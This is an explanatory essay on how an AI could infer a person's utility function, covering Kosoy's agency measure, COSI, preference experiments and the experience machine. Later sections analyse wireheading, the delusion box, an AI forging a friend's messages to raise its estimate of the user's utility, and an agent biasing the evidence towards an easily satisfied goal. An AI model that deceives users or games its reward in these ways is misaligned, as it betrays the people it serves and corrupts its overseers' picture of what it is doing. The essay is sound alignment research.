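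Without that knowledge, different combinations of beliefs and desires can explain the same choices. Suppose a woman takes an umbrella because she thinks there is a 20% chance of rain and values staying dry in the rain at 10. She would do the same if she put the chance at 40% and valued staying dry at 5, with a matching change in how much she minds carrying an umbrella on a dry day. Expected utility depends only on probability multiplied by utility, so we can't tell from her choices which combination is hers. Kosoy therefore suggests trying to recover the product. This would be enough to predict her choices, but an AI with a better weather forecast needs to distinguish her beliefs from her desires, because it should correct only the beliefs.

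Even with a known prior, there is no reason to expect a unique answer for every system. A rock has no particular utility function. Kosoy's hope is that the ambiguity disappears as agency increases, and the uniqueness conjecture was a first attempt to make this precise. It concerned the extreme case of AIXI. Call two utility functions U₁ and U₂ locally equivalent if, for every infinite history, there are a number of steps n, a positive number a and a number b such that

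U₂ = aU₁ + b

for all histories that share its first n steps. In other words, once enough has happened, the two functions differ only in their zero and unit. Kosoy conjectured that if the same policy is AIXI's policy for two computable utility functions, the functions are locally equivalent.

As first stated, this was false. A reader asked whether one could alter a utility function slightly in some region far from anything the optimal policy would do. Kosoy agreed and gave a simple counterexample. Choose an action that the policy never takes, and set the utility of every history that follows it to zero. If utilities run from 0 to 1, the change only makes the action less attractive, so the policy is still optimal, but the two functions now disagree completely about what happens after that action. (The same reader had asked about stretching the whole scale unevenly, for example by squaring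 every utility. That would not be a counterexample, because it changes how the agent ranks gambles.)

Another reader later found a different kind of counterexample, with two utility functions that depend only on how long a certain opening pattern lasts. They convert that length into utility so differently that no choice of zero and unit makes them match. Under reasonable assumptions about the prior, always taking the same action is optimal for both. That policy is too simple to count as very agentic, and nobody has found a similarly concrete example with a very agentic policy. Kosoy thinks some other version of the conjecture may be true.

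The counterexample with the untaken action matters for people. Suppose the smoker would never open a restaurant because she is sure she would run it badly. A utility function that gives zero to every history in which she opens a restaurant fits her policy, and so predicts her behavior, exactly as well as a function that gives a thriving restaurant a very high score. But an AI that could make the restaurant succeed would need to know which function is hers. A revised conjecture could avoid the counterexample by comparing utility functions only on histories that the agent's own policy might produce, but it would then not cover the plans for which a person would most want a more capable machine's help.

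### Imperfect agents

AIXI's utility function would be of little use to an AI assistant, because a perfect agent already chooses as well as possible and the assistant couldn't improve on its choices. Kosoy acknowledges that the inference may become exact only as agency approaches infinity, and that for any finite agency score, errors in the inferred utility function might cancel out whatever the AI gains by pursuing it more effectively.

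To see where the errors come from, suppose that our animal never crosses water, although the water is shallow and there is food on the other side. Because it misses this food, the shortest policy that matches its results now takes only 600 bits, and the score for "seek food" falls to 550. Two other accounts score higher. If the animal wants both to eat and to stay dry, the description takes 70 bits and the shortest equally good policy takes 900, which gives a score of 830. If it wants only food but is convinced that water is deadly, the description takes 75 bits and the score is 825.

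Under the formula, the explanation that the animal dislikes water beats the explanation that it has a false belief by 5 bits, but changing the programming language could easily reverse the result. The difference matters to an AI acting for the animal, which should build a bridge if the animal dislikes getting wet but might only need to show it a safe crossing if the animal is mistaken. The explanation that the animal wants only food, has an ordinary view of water and fears it in error comes a distant last, because the measure has no separate allowance for systematic error. It can only account for the error by lowering the score for a goal or by making the goal or the beliefs more complicated.

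Kosoy expected early on that an imperfect agent's utility function would be somewhat ambiguous, and suggested that one could probably resolve the ambiguity arbitrarily or with a cautious method that avoids the worst results. Caution would work well for the animal, since a bridge helps it under either candidate utility function. It would work less well when improving the outcome under one candidate function worsens it under another.

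Kosoy also considers how the AI could outdo the person. One proposal is to give it more actions and observations than the person has, but Kosoy finds this somewhat disappointing because the AI should also be better at thinking. Kosoy prefers to treat a computer as part of the agent's equipment, which the agent can use to run programs and observe their outputs. The AI then pursues the person's goals with a faster computer. This fits mistakes caused by a lack of time or computing power, such as a poor chess move that the player would have improved by calculating further.

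### From a universe to a user

A definition that assigns utility functions to policies doesn't tell an AI what a person's policy is. Nobody can observe what the smoker would do in every situation she might meet. The boundary between her and her environment is also unclear. Her inputs could be the light on her retina or the electrical signals entering her cortex, and her outputs could be only her muscle movements or also her inner monologue. If engineers attach sensors to her muscles, the AI may learn to serve whatever is sending the signals instead of her.

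Kosoy proposes computational superimitation (COSI) to deal with all of this at once. The AI starts with a prior over hypotheses about the entire universe, and the protocol applies the same steps to each one.

The AI first works out which computations the universe is running, using the theory now known as formal computational realism. In an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Kosoy explained that the test is whether the physical universe would look different if a program had a different output. For example, if somebody has run a program on a laptop to check whether a certain enormous number is prime, the opposite answer would have put a different word on the screen, but if nothing has run the program, the opposite answer would change nothing. In intermediate cases, the two versions of the universe overlap, and the size of the overlap determines the probability that the universe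 runs the program.

The test only makes sense if the hypothesis leaves the program's output open, because otherwise there is no second version of the universe to compare. With ordinary probabilities the test fails, and nearly every program counts as running. Kosoy therefore uses infra-Bayesianism, which represents beliefs as sets of probability distributions, so an agent can be uncertain about something without assigning it a single probability.

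The AI then looks for agents among these computations. A person, on this view, is a program that takes a history of observations and actions and returns the next action. Once the AI has the program, it has the whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise. Here Kosoy has used a version of the agency measure that compares a program with randomly chosen policies:

agency for U = −log₂ Pr(a random policy does at least as well on U) − K(U)

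If one random policy in 2^900 gets as much food as the animal, and describing the goal takes 50 bits, the result is again 900 − 50 = 850. A table does extremely well at the goal of being exactly that table, but describing this goal would take so many bits that subtracting them would cancel out the score for achieving it.

The result depends on how we generate the random policies. Suppose the animal makes 10,000 choices between left and right, and we generate each random policy by tossing a coin for every choice. The chance of matching the animal exactly is one in 2^10,000, so "do exactly what this animal does" scores 10,000 − 1,000 = 9,000, far more than "seek food". A reader of an earlier version of the protocol raised this problem for a human brain. The problem goes away if the random policies come from a prior that favours short programs, because the chance of an exact match is then about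 one in 2^1,000 and the score returns to 0. One variant in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* uses such a prior.

Combining the two steps should give what Kosoy calls an agent detector, which takes any hypothesis about the universe and returns the agents in it. The theory would then determine the boundary around a person by finding the program that makes the most sense as an agent. Kosoy speculates that a suitable version would treat part of a person's inner life as communication with an internal computer, so COSI would draw on the person's silent deliberation as well as their visible behavior. But Kosoy also says it is unclear how any of this would turn out for actual humans.

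The AI has to identify which agent to serve among the many in the universe, including animals, other AIs and possibly aliens. In the earlier version, PreDCA, the AI looked for agents that could have prevented it from existing, then used a rough classifier to pick out the humans. This required a model of what humans are like, which Kosoy had no concrete plan for building. The later version identifies the user mainly by causal closeness. If the AI starts up in a room where the smoker is sitting at a terminal, she can see every character it prints, and it can watch her through a camera. This creates a short, tight causal loop between them, which the AI has with no other agent at that point.

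Closeness measures how much information a random action by one agent would give about what another agent observes shortly afterwards. Almost all the information in the AI's actions reaches the smoker, because she reads all of its output. Less information travels from her to the AI, because a camera doesn't record every signal that leaves her brain. The user is the agent with the shortest loop of influence from the AI and back, and COSI uses only her policy from before the AI began to influence her.

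The AI discards any hypothesis that does not contain exactly one user. If the smoker's sister is reading over her shoulder, a correct hypothesis might contain two candidates and be discarded. Kosoy assumes a single user for simplicity and leaves groups for later.

For each remaining hypothesis, the AI infers the user's utility function as described above, and then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility over all the hypotheses. If a hypothesis says the user wants to stop smoking, the AI counts how well she manages to stop, and if it says she wants cigarettes, the AI counts how many she gets. But the AI can't add these figures without a rule for putting them on a common scale, just as one couldn't add the smoker's utility to her sister's without such a rule. Kosoy doesn't think this is the best way to combine the hypotheses and suggests an additional step. The AI would also infer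 each possible user's prior and then choose the outcome of a Nash bargain between the possible users, with the policy with the highest expected utility as the fallback if they don't agree. A Nash bargain maximises the product of everyone's gains over the fallback. Doubling one user's utilities doubles every product and so leaves the choice unchanged, which removes the problem of scale.

These steps specify what the AI should maximise, but none of them is an algorithm that a computer could run. Kosoy hopes that a practical algorithm can approximate the specification, much as existing learning algorithms come close to optimal behaviour in small environments without considering every hypothesis explicitly. The specification is also unfinished. In 2023 Kosoy described the protocol as informal and planned to turn it first into a rigorous toy model and later into a realistic one. The first published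 version of formal computational realism, by Kosoy and Alexander Appel, also placed a strange restriction on which preferences an agent could have. So COSI is still a plan for a definition, and the agency measure is its most precise part.

### Bayesian alternatives

Caspar Oesterheld's *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models* uses Bayes' theorem to attribute goals to physical systems. Its simple model universes are cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to fixed rules. Oesterheld treats a structure in the grid as evidence about that structure's utility function and assigns a probability to each candidate. The purpose is to help preference utilitarians, who want to satisfy everyone's preferences and so need to know whose preferences exist in a world made only of cells. Like Kosoy's measure, the definition can't be computed directly. But because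 it assigns probabilities instead of looking for the best fit, as Kosoy does, it could keep both explanations of the animal that avoids water.

In "Agents and Devices", Laurent Orseau, Simon McGill and Shane Legg ask whether a system is an agent at all. According to Xu and Rivera's *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024), Orseau and his colleagues use a form of Bayesian IRL to calculate the probability that a system is better described as an agent, which has a goal, than as a device, which merely responds to its inputs. The approach follows Dennett's view that whether something is an agent depends on how well that description works for an observer. A score near zero on Kosoy's measure plays a similar role to classifying a system as a device, but Orseau and his colleagues could actually run their calculation, at least in small grid worlds.

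Xu and Rivera look for a measure of goal-directedness that takes even less computation. They generate some policies at random and others by choosing a random reward function and finding a nearly optimal policy for it. They consider a policy more goal-directed the more likely the second method is to produce it, compared with the first. In 10,000 small artificial worlds with ten states and four actions, a simple classifier could often tell the two kinds of policy apart, and the most useful clue was whether the policy stayed in one state. Their measure can suggest that a policy has a goal, but it was not designed to identify the goal, as a definition of someone's utility function must.

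All these methods work best when a system's goal is much simpler than its behaviour, which may not be true of humans. *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* proposes a measure close to Kosoy's, the difference between the complexity of an agent's behaviour and the complexity of the simplest utility function that corresponds to it. The essay points out that human choices may come from a large collection of evolved adaptations, such as a taste for sugar and a fear of heights, that no utility function can summarise much more briefly than a list would. If a person's policy took 1,000 bits and her simplest adequate utility function took 950, Kosoy's formula would give that function a score of at most 50. The function "do exactly what this policy does" would score about 0. That gap is small enough that the choice of programming language could determine which of the two counts as what she wants.

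## Do people have a utility function to be found?

Kosoy's agency measure yields a highest-scoring utility function even for a person who has no consistent goals, so getting one for the smoker doesn't show that she had one all along. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether people have utility functions.

### Inconsistencies as mistakes

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy is unconvinced by the common argument that humans have no utility function because behavioural economics has found that they choose inconsistently. Kosoy suspects that much of this research would fail to replicate, but the main reply doesn't depend on that. When people learn that they have behaved irrationally, they recognise it and behave differently, unless the matter is too minor to be worth the effort. If an inconsistency were part of what someone wanted, they would have no reason to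 correct it. Kosoy therefore attributes irrational behaviour to limited computing power or information, to errors that would vanish in a sufficiently idealised case, or to noise that isn't part of the person's thinking.

The decision theorist Leonard Savage is a good example. The economist Maurice Allais devised two choices that trip up many people. One is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The other is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain million, but then prefer the 10% chance of $5 million to the 11% chance of $1 million. No utility function allows both answers. If nothing has a utility of 0, taking the certain million means that

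u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.89 u($1m)

and so 0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m), which makes the 11% chance of $1 million the better gamble. The pattern violates the independence condition, because an 89% chance of $1 million is common to the certain million and the gamble against it, and should make no difference to which is better. Savage called his version of this condition the sure-thing principle. He gave the popular answers himself, noticed the conflict and reversed one of them, writing that he had "corrected an error".

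Kosoy treats the theorems behind expected utility as evidence for it, not proof, and gives more weight to the theories built on it, including game theory and reinforcement learning. Kosoy thinks critics would do better to offer a superior alternative or a concrete problem that expected utility can't solve. Kosoy's argument is a good reason to use expected utility in a theory of ideal agents, but a weaker reason to think that a particular human has a utility function.

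A more general argument is that asking what an AI should do assumes that some answers are better than others by a standard people care about. If the smoker had no values, an AI could not serve her badly, and there would be no alignment problem to solve. That seems right, but it shows just that she has values. The question requires only that she prefer some outcomes to others, while a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function also requires that she be able to compare every pair of outcomes and that she rank gambles by their expected utility.

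### The inner rational agent

Welfare economists face a similar problem when people choose inconsistently. Many attribute the inconsistencies to error and try to reconstruct the consistent preferences underneath. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden call this preference purification. They object that it treats a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell, which distorts the agent's consistent preferences through inattention, poor memory or weak self-control. Psychologists have found many mechanisms that could cause such distortions, but they haven't found an inner agent with consistent preferences.

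Suppose a man in a cafeteria takes whichever is at the front of the counter, cake or fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden ask what he would choose if he had full information, unlimited powers of reasoning and perfect self-control. Perhaps he would still find whatever is at the front more appealing, since that isn't an error of reasoning. So removing all his errors might not leave a preference between cake and fruit that is independent of where they are.

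Kosoy could reply that the man would regard the cake's position as irrelevant once somebody pointed it out. He might, but he would then have to decide what he wanted, and he might settle on a preference he had never held before. His willingness to correct himself is evidence that he wants to be consistent, but not that he already had consistent preferences for an observer to find.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes isn't surprised by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems. In Byrnes's view, humans don't pursue a utility function, except in the empty sense that anything can be modelled as pursuing one, so there is no reason to expect an objectively best way of fitting one to them. Byrnes suggests that a machine could instead learn to predict people, and then learn a loose concept of wanting from labelled examples, such as wanting to take a walk or wanting to be accepted. New factory workers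 learn their colleagues' word for a machine fault similarly, without a definition, and some cases remain unclear. The people who label the examples would supply the normative assumptions that behaviour can't. But a powerful AI would probably consider many outcomes unlike any of the examples, and a loose concept may leave it unclear whether people want them.

Experiments could help settle part of this disagreement. If people's inconsistencies disappear when they think them over, the utility model may describe a thoughtful person well even though it describes everyday behaviour badly.

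### Showing people their violations

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether others would react as Savage did. They gave 29 people hypothetical choices like Allais's and arguments for the sure-thing principle, but violations persisted. Humphrey and Kruse ran a similar test with 147 people and real payments (*Who accepts Savage's axiom now?*, 2024), and violations again persisted despite the arguments.

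A more elaborate experiment gave results closer to what Kosoy would expect. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, recruited 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, and used coloured circles to explain six rules of consistent choice to them. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it make a later choice for them. About 85% let the rule decide. They then made 33 choices between lotteries with prizes of up to $30, picked to provoke violations. People who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as people who hadn't. Finally, participants saw each conflict between a rule they had accepted and their own choices. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was, and any of these decisions could determine their payment.

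Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of the 468 violations, dropped the rule in 13% and left the conflict alone in 37%. The results varied a great deal from rule to rule. (In the few remaining cases, participants changed both the rule and their choices, or made changes that still broke the rule.)

| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
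|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency: give the same answer when the same choice comes up again | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives: if you pick an option from three, still pick it when one of the others is gone | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity: if you pick A over B and B over C, pick A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence: ignore a part that two lotteries share, whatever it is | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
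| Independence: keep your preference between two lotteries when each is mixed with the same third one | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance: pick the lottery with the better chance of reaching any given prize | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

People who resolved a conflict usually changed their choices to fit the rule, but some may have done so simply because it was a rule. To check, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, such as picking C over A after picking A over B and B over C. Only about 10% of participants accepted these. When those participants then broke an opposite rule, they changed their choices to fit it in 20% of cases and dropped the rule in 35%.

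The same check supports independence, the rule that Allais's choices break, much less. In a follow-up with 500 people online, participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31% of violations, and to fit its opposite in 31% as well. Nielsen and Rehbeck also tested them on questions with tempting wrong answers. Low scorers were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop the rule, while high scorers were about equally likely to do either. If careful thought led people to see these violations as mistakes, one would expect high scorers to favour changing their choices more than low scorers did.

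Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time, adjusting for the many violations contributed by some participants. Participants were reliably more willing to correct their choices to fit a sensible rule than to fit its opposite for only two rules, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. The consistency rule might have been a third, but too few people had accepted its opposite for a useful comparison. Bayle and colleagues then tested irrelevant alternatives on 451 new participants online. On average, those who had accepted the rule and broken it corrected 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The effect Kosoy describes is therefore real for this rule, but participants left most of their violations uncorrected.

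One could defend Kosoy's argument against these numbers. The prizes were small, and Kosoy makes an exception for matters that aren't worth the effort. Fatigue may also have made people leave more conflicts unresolved. In a version of the experiment with more conflicts to consider, they left 33% unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not understand why their choices break the more complicated rules, even after an explanation. If so, violations of independence could still be mistakes. But Kosoy's argument relies on people *recognising* their irrationality, so unrecognised mistakes don't support it.

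Some people also understand a rule and reject it. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that the absurd opposites had made the sensible rules look better than they otherwise would. They left the opposites out and tested 237 students in Bonn on four rules: dominance, transitivity, branch independence and a version of consistency. Their lottery displays showed what each option would pay on the same random draw, which made it easier to see why someone might want to break a rule. One pair, adapted from an earlier experiment, looked like this:

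| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but A gives a 42% chance of €9 and B only 38%, so A is better according to the dominance rule. But with A, there is a 20% chance of getting nothing when B would have paid €30. With B, the most anyone can miss out on is €21. A person who hates that kind of regret might choose B even though she understands that A has better odds.

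Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person corrected it and ended up endorsing the rule, and as intentional if the person kept it and ended up rejecting the rule. About a quarter of the 948 person-rule combinations fitted either definition, and roughly 70% of those were intentional. Intentional violations clearly outnumbered mistakes for every rule except dominance, where they were about equal. Even transitivity, which did well in the earlier data, lost much of its support when people could see reasons for breaking it.

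A defender of utility functions could describe the outcomes more finely. Getting nothing when one could have had €30 would then be a different outcome from just getting nothing, and a utility function could score the two differently. This makes the choices of the person who chose B consistent. But with fine enough descriptions, any behaviour fits some utility function, so we learn nothing about her by saying that she has one.

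These results make Kosoy's argument more plausible for simple consistency than for independence. Someone who breaks independence on purpose may still rank all lotteries from best to worst, but no assignment of utilities to the prizes will make the lotteries' average utilities match her ranking. Kosoy's agency measure relies on such averages, so it would have to treat her considered attitude to risk as incompetence or assign her a more complicated goal that happens to produce the same choices.

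### Values without a common scale

The experiments didn't test completeness, the condition that a person can compare any two options, because participants had to choose one lottery or the other. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people often can't compare their options. Its example is a person who must either stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to one that offers material security but no political freedom. She may care about both freedom and security but have no rate at which she would trade one for the other. Philosophers call such values incommensurable. The paper also cites experiments by Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl, and by Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti, as evidence that people have incomplete preferences.

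Having no preference is different from being indifferent. If the would-be emigrant were exactly indifferent, an extra £100 for staying would make her prefer to stay. If it wouldn't, she has what Tan and colleagues call a preferential gap.

A set of utility functions can represent such gaps. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that if someone's preferences satisfy the other von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions but may be incomplete, there is a set 𝒰 of utility functions such that

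A is at least as good as B exactly when E[u(A)] ≥ E[u(B)] for every u in 𝒰.

If the functions disagree about which option is better, she has no preference between them.

Suppose the smoker cares about calm and health. A year of smoking scores 9 for calm and 2 for health, and a year without cigarettes scores 2 for calm and 9 for health. She has no exact exchange rate between the two, but any weight on calm from 0.4 to 0.6 seems reasonable to her, with the rest on health. The next table compares smoking and stopping at different weights. It also includes stopping with a holiday, which raises the calm score for stopping from 2 to 3.

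| Weight on calm | Smoking | Stopping | Stopping with a holiday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 4.80 | 6.20 | 6.60 |
| 0.50 | 5.50 | 5.50 | 6.00 |
| 0.55 | 5.85 | 5.15 | 5.70 |
| 0.60 | 6.20 | 4.80 | 5.40 |

She definitely prefers stopping with a holiday to stopping without one, because it ranks higher under every weight. But smoking ranks above stopping under some weights and below it under others, even when stopping comes with a holiday.

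A definition that must produce a single utility function has to fix one weight. An AI that can offer the holiday will get her to stop smoking if the weight is 0.50 and keep her smoking if it is 0.55. She has no view on which weight is right, so something other than her preferences has to determine it. With Kosoy's agency measure, that might be simplicity, because "weigh both equally" has a shorter description than a weight of 0.55. With a Boltzmann planner, it would be how often she happens to pick each option. If she has to choose somehow and smokes slightly more often than not, the formula will imply that she prefers smoking.

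Kosoy has suggested that a definition could also return all the functions that score close to the maximum. Much then depends on how the AI interprets the set. If it assumes that one of the functions is the true one and treats every weight between 0.4 and 0.6 as equally likely, each option has the same expected utility as it would at a weight of 0.5. The AI will then behave as if she had a single utility function with equal weights. It may also keep watching her for evidence about the true weight, although no such evidence exists.

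An AI could respect the gaps by acting for her only when all the functions agree and leaving other decisions to her. But it would need to keep track of its earlier decisions. Suppose she is about to stop smoking and take the holiday. Her preferences don't rule out a swap to smoking, or a later swap from smoking to stopping without the holiday. After both swaps she has lost the holiday and gained nothing. The AI can prevent this by never moving her to an option worse than one she has already given up. Tan and colleagues likewise argue that an agent can be rational even if no utility function could represent its preferences.

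They propose modelling human decisions as a three-step process. A person evaluates the options by each of her values separately, weighs the values against each other as far as she can, and then decides. They largely agree with Kosoy that many apparent biases come from limited time and computing power. But they think people construct many of their preferences while deciding, so an AI that waits for the smoker to think about calm and health may see her form a new preference.

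Kosoy suggested settling such ambiguities arbitrarily. That would do little harm to someone who can't choose between two holidays, and she might be glad to let the AI pick. But someone who can't decide whether to leave her country may want to make that decision herself, even if she has no preference between the two lives.

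## Is a person's utility about experiences, the world or their own concepts?

Inferring someone's utility function means choosing among candidate functions, each of which assigns numbers to some kind of input. In most inverse reinforcement learning, the input is a state, and an engineer decides what information each state includes. In Kosoy's agency measure, the input is a history of actions and observations. If a person cares about something the input leaves out, no amount of data will lead to the right function, because it isn't among the candidates.

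Suppose the smoker has a friend, Ines, from an online group for people trying to stop smoking. They have written to each other every Sunday for years but have never met. The smoker wants Ines to be happy. That wish could be about the messages the smoker reads, about Ines herself, or about the smoker's own concept of Ines. The difference usually doesn't matter, but an AI that can write convincing messages could satisfy a wish about the messages without making Ines happy.

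### Experiences

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, maximises the rewards it observes, so its utility depends only on its inputs. Give the smoker a utility function of this kind and compare two worlds. In one, Ines is happy and writes cheerful messages. In the other, Ines is miserable and has stopped writing, and a program sends the messages that a happy Ines would have sent, with an excuse whenever the smoker suggests meeting. Whatever policy π the smoker follows, each history h has the same probability in both worlds. Her expected utility is

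E(U | π) = Σ P(h | π) U(h)

and every term in the sum is the same in both. So no function over histories can make her prefer the world in which Ines really is happy.

An agent with such a function also has a reason to deceive itself. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box", which lets an agent rewrite its observations before receiving them. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) sets out their argument. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists. The box gives a constant reward of 1, so choosing to use it is worth at least P. Suppose that without using the box, the agent would average 0.8 if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't. Ignoring the box is then worth at most 0.8P + (1 − P), which is less than P when P exceeds 5/6. The agent can raise P above 5/6 by exploring. Researchers call this kind of behaviour wireheading, after rats that neglected eating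 to activate a wire in their brains' pleasure centres.

Humans might be the same, though more uneasy about it. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great poem or being loved. In his 1989 version, people enter for life and forget having done so. Others can enter too, so nobody needs to stay outside to help them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, philosophers long treated people's reluctance to enter as a decisive objection to the theory that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. That objection has to infer what is good for people from what they want. A definition of someone's utility function doesn't require this inference, because it only has to capture what she wants, but it still matters why she refuses.

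Most people say they would refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. When Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, gave first-year students Nozick's scenario, 66 of 79 (84%) preferred reality. Hindriks and Douven later found that 71% did so with a shorter version. In 2010, however, Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave. When the life outside would be worse, only 3 of 24 people chose reality. If people valued reality for its own sake, it shouldn't matter whether they start inside or outside the machine. De Brigard attributed the difference to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still defends this explanation, along with risk aversion, and points to users of virtual worlds such as Second Life who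 find meaning there.

A figure of three out of 24 is unreliable, and leaving the machine also meant losing everyone the participants knew. Experiments by Basil Smith suggest that this loss exaggerated the bias. But when De Brigard said only that life outside would be quite unlike the life participants had known, 59% still chose to stay, as did 71% in Smith's similar test on a broader sample from two countries.

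Weijers tried to reduce status quo bias by asking about a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine. A small majority, 55%, thought he should choose the machine. In an earlier version of the experiment, which allows a cleaner comparison, 60% (75 of 124) favoured the machine for a stranger with that history and 48% (45 of 93) for a stranger without it. The bias therefore seems real, but it moved the answers by only about 12 points in this comparison. Weijers concludes that the less biased scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories that base well-being on mental states alone.

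A third of those who refused Nozick's machine in Weijers's study ignored the terms of the scenario, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. In a study by Guido Löhr, one philosopher refused because his girlfriend would be sad. Someone testing a theory of well-being has to discount this answer, because Nozick told readers to set other people's needs aside. But it is useful evidence about the philosopher's utility function, because it shows that he cares about his girlfriend's sadness even though he would never observe it from inside the machine.

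Two other experiments vary what people give up. Hindriks and Douven replaced the machine with a pill that brings the same pleasure but leaves perception of the world intact, and acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. People may mind losing touch with the world more than they mind artificial pleasure, although the rise may also be because a pill is more familiar than a machine. Rowland asked which of two equally pleasant lives a stranger should choose, and more than 90% picked the one in touch with reality. He didn't let them answer that the lives were equally good, so anybody with the slightest doubt that only pleasure matters would pick that life. The result is therefore weak evidence of how *much* people value reality.

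A definition of utility doesn't have to settle who is right about the experience machine, because a function over states of the world can describe people on both sides. Experiences are part of the world, so it can describe someone who cares only about experiences. A function over experiences would leave out anyone who cares about more than that, so states of the world are the safer input even if such people are a minority.

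### States of the world

Hibbard proposes that an agent calculate utility by inferring a model of the world from its actions and observations, then applying its utility function to that model. His own motives seem to work this way. His dogs are out of sight, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges them reasonably happy. He wants them to be well, so he has a reason to avoid delusions about them. He can watch a film without harm because it changes only his model of a make-believe world.

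If q is the agent's model and z a possible history of the model's internal states, the utility of a history h is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) u_q(h, z)

Suppose an AI uses this formula, with a utility of 1 if Ines is happy and 0 if she isn't. A cheerful message normally makes it 95% likely that she is happy, so the history is worth 0.95. If the AI forged the message, its own history includes the forgery, so the message is no evidence about Ines. The probability drops back to, say, 60%, and the AI gains nothing by forging. But the smoker's history doesn't include the forgery, so an AI that applied the formula to the smoker's history would get 0.95 and have a reason to forge the message.

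*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) likewise finds that an agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility depends only on the underlying state. The paper distinguishes self-delusion from a subtler problem, in which an agent still learning its utility function biases the evidence towards a function that is easier to satisfy. For example, an AI could arrange to receive messages saying that the smoker wants very little.

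Hibbard's proposal also requires the designer to say what the utility function refers to in the model. In chess, the designer knows the whole model in advance, but an agent in the physical world has to learn most of it. The designer therefore supplies specifications, such as Ines's name, address and photograph, which the agent tries to match to something in the model it learns. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps looking. Hibbard demonstrates the method with two simple examples but doesn't prove that it prevents self-delusion in general.

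Even a successful match may not last, because the agent may later adopt a better model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things and states in a model. For example, an agent might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms. AIXI avoids such crises because its goal is defined over its inputs, which stay the same whatever it believes, but de Blanc wants agents to care about the world.

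De Blanc proposes translating the agent's old goal into its new model of the world. In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc's program searches for maps in both directions between the new places and the old ones that let each model predict the other's movements and observations as accurately as possible. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end to its old counterpart, the new second place to the old second and the new fourth to the old third. It split the new middle place almost equally between the old second and third.

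The utility of a new place is the average utility of the old places it maps to. The right-hand end therefore scores 1 and everywhere else 0, as it should. If the goal had been to stand in the second place, the new second place would score 1 and the middle about 0.5. That 0.5 comes from a rule for making the two models resemble each other, not from the old goal, and the agent might have preferred another rule. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models, and suggests studying how humans reinterpret their values when their theories change.

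### A person's own concepts

De Blanc's agent has to translate between its own two theories, whereas an AI working for the smoker has to translate her theory into its own. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth describes this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. People mostly value latent variables, which are things that their models of the world contain but their senses don't report directly. The smoker sees words on a screen and infers a friend with moods. She wants her friend to *be* happy, whatever she believes. But "friend" and "happy" are concepts in her model, which may be wrong. Wentworth gives the example of a person who wants ghosts to be happy. If ghosts don't exist, it isn't clear what satisfying this wish would mean.

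Suppose Ines never existed, and a con man has written every message, hoping to ask for money one day. A utility function over the smoker's observations still assigns the Sunday messages their full value. For a function over states of the world, somebody has to decide what "Ines" refers to. If the smoker cares about whoever has been writing to her, the AI should look after the con man, but if she cares about a woman with the life described in the messages, there is nobody to look after. An AI that reasons with the smoker's model will make bad predictions, because in that model Ines writes the messages. If the AI uses its own, better model, it will predict well but find no Ines to make happier.

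Most friends do exist, and Wentworth thinks many latent variables correspond to something real. An alien with a very different view of the world could still notice that studying one tree tells it a lot about other trees. The problem is to work out which variables correspond to something and what they correspond to, and to define "correspond" precisely enough for an AI to act on it.

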